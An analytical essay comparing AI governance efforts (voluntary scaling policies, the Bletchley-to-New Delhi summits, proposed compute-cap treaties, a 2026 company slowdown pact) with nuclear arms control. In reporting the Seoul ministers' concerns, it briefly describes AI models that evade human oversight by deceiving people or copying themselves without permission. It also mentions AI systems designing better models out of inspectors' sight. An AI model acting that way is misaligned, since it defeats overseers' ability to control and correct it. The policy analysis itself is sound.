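On this model, the main weakness of a safety policy is that nobody reliably detects and punishes a company that breaks its word. No AI developer can slow a rival by two-thirds, and a company that can rewrite its pledge seldom has to break it. A clause that releases a company when its rivals refuse to hold back matters less, because a developer that stays safe no matter what earns 0.6 against an unsafe rival and cannot influence it.

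The model also leaves out most of what people fear from AI. In a disaster, the unsafe developer loses its own earnings and no one else is harmed. Han and colleagues' finding that racing is better for everyone at low risk therefore covers only the developers. If a disaster could kill people who have no stake in the race, even a small chance of it might justify limits that both companies would rather avoid.

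### A pause prepared in advance, or permission to continue

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, defended these policies in his 2023 essay *RSPs are pauses done right*. He argued that anyone who demands an immediate pause has to explain when it would end, and that a scaling policy does this by tying the pause to specific dangers and the safeguards that would resolve them. Holden Karnofsky made a related case in 2024 for what he called if-then commitments, which require certain protections to be in place if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. People who disagree about how soon such a model will arrive can still agree on what to do when it does, and nobody has to slow down before then.

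Both are good arguments for a policy that actually stops development when the safeguards aren't ready, which is why the February 2026 rewrite mattered so much. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on in making important decisions. A defender can say that a promise to pause unilaterally would have done little good, since rivals would have continued. That may be true, but it would have been just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise.

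Some critics had objected to the policies from the beginning. Siméon Campos, who founded a French AI safety organization, argued in 2023 that they set no acceptable level of risk and that the phrase "responsible scaling" presupposed that scaling would continue. His argument is a version of the legitimation claim and resembles Thailand's complaint that a threshold on nuclear tests made smaller tests look acceptable. A finding that a model is below a threshold can sound like approval, but the critics quoted here have kept objecting, as the non-aligned diplomats did after SALT I.

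Anthropic's argument for staying at the frontier also has something in common with the argument for building weapons as bargaining chips. A company builds powerful models partly to influence how the industry restrains them. It may gain that influence, but the models will exist even if no one else agrees to restraint.

Wildeford stands between the two camps. He thinks voluntary promises let companies learn which practices work before governments make them compulsory, as airlines did, and that courts may use common industry practice to decide whether a company was negligent. But he points to Google, which promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance and withdrew the promise in early 2025. He notes that companies can break such promises with few immediate consequences, and that a harm on the scale some researchers fear from AI might leave no chance to learn from the mistake.

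### What became law

The defenders' best evidence is that governments have since turned parts of these policies into law. GovAI says company frameworks served as a foundation for the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

- The EU's code of practice of July 2025 gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter must define levels of risk and decide whether a model's risk is acceptable before they put it on the market.
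- SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents, generally within 15 days.
- The RAISE Act, signed in New York that December, takes a similar approach but gives companies 72 hours to report.

AI safety commitments moved from company policy into law faster than the incrementalists made progress on nuclear weapons. The first company policy appeared in 2023 and the California law two years later, while 19 years separated SALT I from START. The laws might have come without the policies, since European politicians had been working on the AI Act since 2021. But legislators would have had to invent much of the content, and companies could have argued more credibly that it was unworkable. The quick move to legislation also counts, so far, against the claim that commitments reduce the pressure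 for stronger measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), now presents principles for legislation alongside his company's voluntary steps.

The laws have also expanded the list of risks that companies had chosen to assess. OpenAI's first framework tracked the danger that a model could be too persuasive, but the 2025 version dropped it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document, has risk levels for the four risks that the European code requires its signatories to assess: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

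But SB 53 mostly requires companies to keep promises they write themselves. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic also handles these legal requirements in separate documents, so California can't necessarily enforce the promises in its scaling policy. The argument made by Downs and colleagues applies here, because a penalty for breaking a promise gives a company another reason to promise only what it already planned to do.

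The penalties are also small. A violation of SB 53 can cost a developer up to $1 million, whereas punishment worked in the model by Han and colleagues because it made cheaters lose the race.

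## Summit declarations and the acceptance of national AI competition

Governments could impose penalties large enough to change how AI companies compete. Since 2023 they have held four large summits on AI, at Bletchley Park in England, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and each produced a declaration. None of the declarations is legally binding or limits what a company or country may build.

The nuclear critics' complaints about high ceilings and redirection don't apply to agreements that set no limits, but their complaints about legitimation and public pressure might. Some critics think the summits made it seem normal, and even responsible, for countries to compete for the lead in AI.

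### What governments signed

| | Bletchley, Nov. 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, Feb. 2025 | New Delhi, Feb. 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 and the EU (ministers) | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |
| United States | signed | signed | did not sign | signed |
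| China | signed | did not sign | signed | signed |
| Catastrophic risk | warns of it | describes specific severe risks | no mention | no mention |
| Limits | none | none, but a plan to propose thresholds | none | none |
| Announced at about the same time | British and American safety institutes; £300 million for British AI computing | a South Korean support package of about $19 billion for chipmakers | €109 billion of investment in France; an EU plan to raise €200 billion | over $200 billion of expected investment in India |

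In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), governments warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either deliberate or unintentional, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. But they promised only to study the risks together and to develop their own policies, which could differ from country to country. They also recommended considering a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation, so the enthusiasm for AI's opportunities at later summits was not completely new.

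Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reprinted the Seoul texts in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders at Seoul presented safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals. Their ministers were more specific about the dangers than the Bletchley signatories had been, describing models that might help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

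The Paris statement, in the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), contains no thresholds and does not mention the plan to propose them. The signatories praised the earlier summits' work on safety, but the only AI risk they promised to keep addressing was to "information integrity". The United States and Britain did not sign. The US government gave no immediate reason, Reuters reported, while a British spokesperson said the country would sign only what was in its national interest. The British government also complained that the text contained too little on global governance, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*.

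A year later the United States, China, Britain and Russia all endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with the full list of endorsers. The declaration calls for secure and trustworthy AI but never uses the words "risk" or "safety", whereas the Bletchley text uses "risk" 18 times and the Paris text uses it once. The New Delhi signatories took note of a series of charters, platforms and playbooks, nearly all of them explicitly voluntary. The declaration had the most signatories of the three and the least demanding commitments, as Downs and colleagues would have expected.

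### How the summits might have encouraged competition

The change of subject was most obvious in Paris, 15 months after the series began as a safety summit. The US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he told the summit. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and promised that American AI would remain the world's gold standard. By New Delhi, some policymakers thought the event felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026).

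A summit can also let a government look cooperative while it competes. At the New Delhi summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected centralized oversight of AI and urged other countries to build on American technology. On the sidelines, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance that aims to secure chip supplies and counter Chinese AI. The United States and China then endorsed the same declaration about sharing AI's benefits with humanity, which neither had to change its plans to do.

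Governments now openly describe national leadership in AI as a goal. The Trump administration called its July 2025 plan *Winning the Race*, and began it by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. Under the plan, American diplomats were to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that govern AI. Three days after its release, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. Li warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

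Li's proposal could widen access to AI, but it would also give China more influence over the rules. In *The AI Governance Arms Race* (2024), Raluca Csernatoni of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, had argued that governments and institutions compete to govern AI as well as to build it. Creating a forum to moderate this competition can therefore also be a way to compete.

These examples show that governments competed at the summits. To show that the summits legitimized this competition, a critic needs someone who stopped objecting to it although nothing had improved, as happened in the nuclear case. Britain comes closest. It refused to sign the Paris statement partly because the text had too little on global governance, then endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which has even less. But Britain made the same choice as the United States both times, so it may have been following Washington.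 In November 2026 it also called for much stronger international rules, which a government that had accepted an unrestrained race would be unlikely to do.

Campaigners also continue to object. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, complained to Nolan that participants in New Delhi had discussed loss of control and threats to national security with more urgency than ever, but only in the corridors. The official outcome omitted these risks.

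### Whether the race needed the summits

Countries were competing over AI long before Bletchley. In 2017 China's government set itself the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In 2019 Trump signed an executive order on maintaining American leadership in AI, and in October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, which gave investors a strong reason to spend more, regardless of what diplomats were doing. The largest investment plan of early 2025, the $500 billion Stargate project, was announced at the White House three weeks before the Paris summit.

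The huge sums announced at the summits are weaker evidence than they seem that the summits encouraged investment. In New Delhi, India's electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said he expected more than $200 billion of investment within two years. The Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani had pledged about that much between them, but Reliance was spreading its $110 billion over seven years and Adani its $100 billion through 2035. At an even pace, the two would spend a little over $50 billion in the first two years. Microsoft's promise of $50 billion for developing countries by 2030 built on $17.5 billion it had committed to India the year before. Companies often save such announcements for a big event, so many of these projects would probably have gone ahead without one.

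The change in the declarations' language may also have been a result of the race rather than a cause of it. Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit, and France, as host, wanted to attract investment. If governments had already become less interested in safety, their joint statements would have changed whether or not the summits had any influence.

A more dismissive view is that the declarations had no effect on competition or safety. The lapsed plan for risk thresholds supports this view. Ministers from 27 countries agreed to work towards a proposal by a set date, but nine months later the Paris signatories did not mention it.

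Cabinet papers would help distinguish these explanations, but most governments keep them secret for decades. If the summits encouraged competition, the papers should show officials citing them as a reason to spend more on AI or regulate it less. If the race had other causes, the same plans should appear in drafts written before the summit invitations were sent. If the declarations had no effect, the papers should show that officials also ignored them when writing safety policy.

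Until then, researchers could compare the four host countries with similar countries that did not host. If hosting a summit had an effect, Britain, South Korea, France and India should have shifted further towards promoting AI than countries such as Germany, Japan and Canada. But four hosts make a very small sample, and governments may volunteer to host because they already want AI investment.

Judging by the public evidence, the race would probably have grown about as fast without the summits. They made it easier for competing governments to present themselves as responsible, but there is little sign that any of them needed this cover to compete.

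### Institutes, a shared report and a hot line

Defenders of the summits can point to practical results. At Bletchley the United States announced an institute to evaluate the most advanced models, as Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023) reported. Britain launched one too, and other countries followed, including Japan and Singapore. The Seoul leaders agreed to build an international network of these institutes to share testing methods and information about models. This is the best evidence that the summits had an effect. Britain already had a government team working on frontier AI, so it might have founded an institute anyway, but the summits probably led other countries to copy it sooner.

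These institutes could lay the groundwork for AI limits, as the SALT experts did for START, since governments that someday want an enforceable limit will need tests that both sides accept. But the SALT experts' work did not lead to deep cuts until politics changed. Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, still depends largely on companies' cooperation.

The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by experts from many countries, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It gives governments a common account of what AI can do and what could go wrong. Full editions appeared shortly before the Paris and New Delhi summits, but neither summit's declaration mentions the report.

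Contact between the United States and China is harder to credit to the summits. Both countries signed the Bletchley declaration, and two weeks later Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI. The talks took place in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The talks and the nuclear agreement came from meetings between the two presidents, though Bletchley may have made AI easier to raise.

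The same is true of their 2026 agreement, made during Xi's state visit to Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts. These are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The two governments set up a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

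Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said they should have no illusions about their differences while they competed for supremacy. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

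Schelling would have recognized the alert channel as arms control. Like the 1963 hot line, it could stop an accident from turning into a confrontation, and it leaves both sides free to build whatever they want. A critic who wants the race to stop can fairly say that the channel manages the race. It may still be valuable, especially if one country's AI system attacks the other's computers without orders and the government under attack has to decide quickly whether the attack was deliberate.

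### The Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to get more than this from the G20, a group of large economies that it will chair in 2027. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" built on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
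- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

The compact would restore safety, which the Paris and New Delhi texts had dropped. Burnham warned that AI may soon be able to improve itself without human direction, which he called a dangerous tipping point. His proposal is evidence against the idea that the summits permanently replaced safety with opportunity. It also suggests that summit language changes with events, since the British government had signed the New Delhi declaration only nine months earlier.

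The first guardrail would be very demanding if governments took it literally. The institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A government that insisted on control and accepted this warning would have to stop developers from building those systems until better methods existed. Burnham's announcement contains no such ban, so companies can endorse the guardrail as an aim while they continue building.

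Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Britain also intends to seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. A good argument for this order is that a British law would not bind most frontier developers' work abroad. But it also resembles what the nuclear critics said about public pressure, because the prospect of an international agreement has become a reason to wait. How serious this is depends on how long the talks take and whether they produce anything. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the United States and China on board, and Trump's remarks in September suggest that he would resist a binding limit.

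### Who was left out

The summits gradually included more countries. Three of Africa's 54 states signed at Bletchley, seven in Paris and 12 in New Delhi. But more than half of the UN's 193 members did not endorse the New Delhi declaration, and endorsing it gave a country little influence over frontier AI. Nolan reports that the United States and China together control about 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

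In 2024 an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General examined seven international initiatives on AI governance, including the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, and found that seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. The General Assembly responded in August 2025 by creating two forums open to the whole membership. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, whom the Assembly appointed in February 2026 over American opposition. The other is a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026.

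These forums give most countries a seat that the early summits did not offer, but they give no one a way to restrain the leading developers. The panel can assess evidence but cannot tell governments what to do, the dialogue cannot make binding rules, and neither covers military AI. Egeland's account of the 1978 disarmament session suggests the further danger that a promised role in negotiations can win countries' support even if nobody builds less.

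In the 1970s, non-aligned diplomats mostly wanted the superpowers to have fewer nuclear weapons, whereas many governments outside the AI race want better access to AI. The New Delhi declaration is largely about access, with passages on affordable computing, training and the spread of useful applications. For these governments, a summit that promotes AI may be a success, so including them does not necessarily add pressure to slow AI development. They might still want limits on the most dangerous systems, but the declaration they signed in New Delhi contains no call for such limits.

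## Caps on AI training compute and what they would leave free

None of the summit declarations limits what anyone may build, but a compute cap would. Its supporters want governments to agree by treaty on an upper limit to the computing power used to train an AI model. Critics of SALT would ask whether the limit is low enough to stop anything, and what developers could still improve while staying under it.

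### A ceiling with inspectors

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed banning the development of AI systems that use more than an agreed amount of computing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a detailed treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, and want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to make it safe. They think that could take decades.

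Their unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic. The draft sets these limits:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors must approve the training run in advance.
- Below 10²², anyone may train without asking.
- Developers may keep models that already exist, but may not give them more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.

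The United States and China would run the agreement through a council on which each has a veto. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of the widely used H100 AI chips would have to move to a declared site that inspectors can visit. At their rated speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Breaking the ban with unmonitored chips would therefore be very slow, at least with the methods of 2025.

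### What efficiency adds up to

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, supports an agreement but points out that even a compute cap below the amounts developers commonly use would not pause AI development. Developers would still produce better models by improving their training data and algorithms.

Suppose the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, a training run at the cap has an effective compute of g^t times the cap, meaning that the same result would have taken that much computing with the first year's methods. Scher and colleagues set g at 3, based on a 2024 study.

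That figure may now be too low, because AI systems do a growing share of AI research. If two years of efficiency gains came in one year, g would be 9. Nobody has measured such a rate, but METR's calculation for Anthropic put overall progress at close to double its normal pace.

| Years under the cap | Gain in effective compute if g = 3 | Gain if g = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times | 9 times |
| 2 | 9 times | 81 times |
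| 3 | 27 times | 729 times |
| 5 | 243 times | 59,049 times |

The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, three times the proposed cap. If g is 3, a developer could match that model within the cap after one year.

The cap would still slow the growth of effective compute. Without it, developers would also use about four times as much computing each year, by the lower end of a 2024 estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. With efficiency tripling each year as well, effective compute would grow twelvefold annually. After three years it would be 1,728 times its starting level without the cap and 27 times with it.

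A cap below the size of current training runs would block something developers are already doing, whereas the SALT launcher limits never did that to the United States. Some of the engineers and chips meant for giant runs would probably move to efficiency work, so redirection is a more serious worry here than it was with MIRVs. But to cancel the cap's effect, this extra work would have to raise the yearly efficiency gain from threefold to twelvefold. That would be hard, especially if some improvements can be tested only in large runs. The result might resemble the building of treaty cruisers in the 1920s, when navies did shift to what the agreement allowed, but the new competition was smaller than the one it replaced.

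This is less reassuring if AI speeds up research. With g at 9, progress under the cap would be almost as fast as the twelvefold yearly gain without a cap or the AI speedup. That is slower than the 36-fold gain developers could make with the speedup and no cap, but much too fast to count as a pause.

### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues accept that a compute cap cannot work alone, so they would also restrict research. They are concerned about sudden advances as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need few chips from the start.

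More efficient training also undermines inspection. To keep the same control over what people can train in secret, inspectors would have to lower the 16-chip limit to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. After three years, even a single chip would exceed the limit. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be dangerous, and Scher and colleagues don't want governments to monitor those.

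The council could also respond by lowering the cap. To hold effective compute steady with g at 3, it would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year, from 10²⁴ to about 1.2 × 10²² after four years. The treaty's technical staff could order an urgent cut, but it would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep it.

The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The ban also covers work on better AI chips and on methods for spreading training across many small sites. Researchers could still develop AI for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis. Inspectors would allow only methods on an approved list in the training runs they monitor. An unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research, much as a flight test could reveal a MIRV programme.

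Scher and colleagues also propose that officials interview researchers, track where they work and offer asylum to whistleblowers. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the leading conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers could escape notice.

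Their plan also assumes that people do the research. In August 2025 they judged that existing AI systems did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much just by running. They warned that once systems could, governments would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which would be more invasive. METR's conclusion that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold for automated research by July 2026 suggests that AI systems have reached that point or are close to it. An inspector might confirm that a data centre is only running old models and still miss that those models are designing better ones.

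### Above, at or below current training runs

The Vladivostok ceilings were so high that they barely affected either side's plans. A high cap on training compute would constrain developers sooner, because training runs are growing quickly. If the largest run grew fourfold each year, developers would reach a cap ten times its current size in about 20 months, and one a hundred times its current size in a little over three years. Until then the cap would not restrict them, and governments might cite it as proof that they had the danger under control.

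A cap at the size of the largest existing run would stop the leader from training with more compute but let everyone else catch up. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so American negotiators might resist such a cap, although American companies could still compete on efficiency.

Scher and colleagues set their cap below the compute used to train many existing models. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, so they prefer to err on the low side and leave a margin for some progress in algorithms. They cite START and the Washington Naval Treaty as precedents, since both required real cuts.

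But those treaties made governments scrap ships and missiles, whereas the AI draft lets developers keep using their existing models. A country with better models at signing would keep its advantage until new methods let others catch up. If its best model had used 100 times the permitted computing, catching up would take about four years with g at 3. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among their plan's drawbacks, but the cap might protect that lead at first. China could object for the same reason the Soviet Union objected to a ban on testing MIRVs.

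The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 has been cited as a precedent for numerical caps on training compute. It is an awkward precedent, because critics thought the treaty legitimized the tests it still allowed. A compute cap could likewise legitimize models trained just below the limit, particularly after a few years of better algorithms had made such models more capable.

Governments would also need to know when to raise the cap. Finke examined arms control and environmental treaties and found that none included a definition of success that would end the treaty. He recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If governments couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A country could leave after four months' notice, about as long as the fastest data centre build-out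 so far has taken. Without effective research limits, the initial five years would be enough for a 243-fold gain even if g were 3.

### The companies' proposed slowdown

The 2026 debate was mostly about proposals looser than a treaty. In June, Anthropic called for a way for leading developers and governments to slow or pause frontier development together (Quartz, 2026). In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026). The statement, reprinted by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, warned that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the US government to help create the option of slowing down, not to order a slowdown.

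Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the labs' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, though all would gain from cooperating. In an essay on 12 September, Amodei urged developers to get out of this dilemma by slowing down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said they agreed the same day.

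Competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law. Amodei suggested that the government mediate the talks or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. On 18 September four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four developers. They argued that an agreement to slow progress below its competitive pace harms paying customers.

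*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the subscribers who sued built their complaint from the companies' public statements, but praising a rival's essay is weak evidence of a deal. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the subscribers don't object to companies asking the government for regulation. Evan Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that developers have more legal room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

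Even if the suit fails, it points to a legal problem that SALT's negotiators didn't have. An agreement to train smaller models directly restrains competition, so it is easier to attack in court than an agreement to share safety tests, which does little to restrain it. Companies therefore have a legal reason to prefer the shallow agreements that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom warned about. A waiver that covered only conversations would not remove that incentive.

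Altman has said that pacing does not mean stopping. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, quotes him as saying that progress will stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety measures have significant costs. A slowdown of that kind would manage the race rather than stop it, but it could still be worthwhile if developers used the extra time to make models safer.

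An agreement among AI companies would be difficult to sustain. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wants each company to set its own pace, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, sees no need for new laws. Donald Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. The companies also have no obvious lawful way to punish a rival that breaks its word, although developers in the model by Han and colleagues could do so.

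Satya Nadella of Microsoft supports deliberate pacing but objects to leaving control to "a handful of entities". Araújo Castro made a similar complaint about the superpowers. The leading companies could write rules that protect their own position, even if they sincerely want to reduce the danger.

Some proposals from AI developers would make restraint easier to check. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Musk suggested that competitors get a week or two to examine each new model. But neither measure limits how powerful the next model may be.

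### What a treaty could count

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the comparison with weapons altogether. They argue that AI is a general-purpose capability, so it does not fit a system of counting weapons and capping their number. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning, draft a fraudulent email at noon and help to design a protein in the evening, and an inspector would see no change. (A footnote credits Claude, Anthropic's model, with writing most of the section that contains this argument.)

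They expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, while American courts make American companies comply. They cite Gray's view that arms control must fail between such adversaries, and want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny China advanced chips, the tools to make them, and access to them through the cloud.

Dodge and Hochberg are right that inspectors would struggle to see what people use a model for, which is also the main weakness of Scher and colleagues' research limits. They are less convincing about chips. They cite three men charged in Singapore over the destination of servers containing restricted chips, and at least eleven Chinese entities that sought restricted chips through cloud services, but these cases count against export controls as much as against a treaty. Export controls have the advantage of not requiring China's consent, but a treaty could put inspectors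 inside Chinese data centres. Dodge and Hochberg also cite estimates that the West's hold over key supplies has a half-life of five to ten years, so their alternative would weaken with time too.

Computing power, like the launchers limited by SALT, can be counted but is an imperfect guide to the danger. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

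Missiles, unlike AI models, belonged to governments and had no civilian customers. To honour an AI treaty, governments would first have to bind private companies by law, as the United States did after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty would also deny people products they want. Scher and colleagues would allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. With these exceptions, people would lose fewer of those products, but developers would have an incentive to present general research as work on an exempt use.

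### No obvious point at which to stop

Stable deterrence gave the superpowers a reason to stop building more missiles, which added little once each side could retaliate after any attack. Nobody has identified a point at which more AI capability would similarly add little, and a leading developer may be able to use its models to extend its lead. Experts also disagree about the main danger. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether the greatest risk comes from the uncertain period before AI reaches human-level general ability or from the race itself.

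Schelling wanted each side's missiles to survive an attack, whereas Scher and colleagues want AI chips gathered in known places, partly so that other countries could disable them if a government broke the agreement. This should discourage cheating, but a government that suspects a rival of cheating may also feel it has to strike quickly, a pressure that stable deterrence was meant to remove.

An AI treaty might be easier to keep than a missile treaty in one respect. A superpower that secretly built extra missiles did not expect those missiles to destroy it. If Scher and colleagues are right, superintelligence built with today's methods would probably kill everyone, including its builders. Leaders who believed this would have little reason to cheat, though those who expected the first country with superintelligence to dominate the rest would have a very strong reason to.

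### Limits before the weapons exist

Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, agree with Dodge and Hochberg that AI fits poorly with treaties that count objects. They conclude that restraint should start before a technology takes military forms or becomes hard to restrict. They worry about how AI could affect nuclear and biological weapons, which is a narrower concern than superintelligence.

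In April 2026 their research centre brought together more than 100 experts from governments, universities and AI companies at Asilomar in California, where scientists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering. The organizers later published seven principles, including that decisions to use nuclear weapons must stay under meaningful human control and that AI developers must help anticipate risks.

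Acting early also helped the ABM Treaty, but that treaty set precise limits, which the Asilomar principles lack. Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control nuclear decisions. For now, these commitments require little change from anyone who was already being careful.

Shaw and colleagues see them as a starting point for a new forum where developers and weapons experts can meet regularly. Existing forums have not met this need. At the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, negotiators removed every reference to AI from the draft final document and then failed to agree on a final document.

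A second Asilomar conference is due in April 2027, and Shaw and colleagues want shared thresholds for nuclear and biological risks. A limit on models that can help someone make a biological weapon would be much narrower than a compute cap. It would also be harder to get around with better algorithms, because it would apply to what a model can do rather than how much compute trained it. But it would need tests that developers could not easily game, and someone other than the developers would have to decide when a model had failed.
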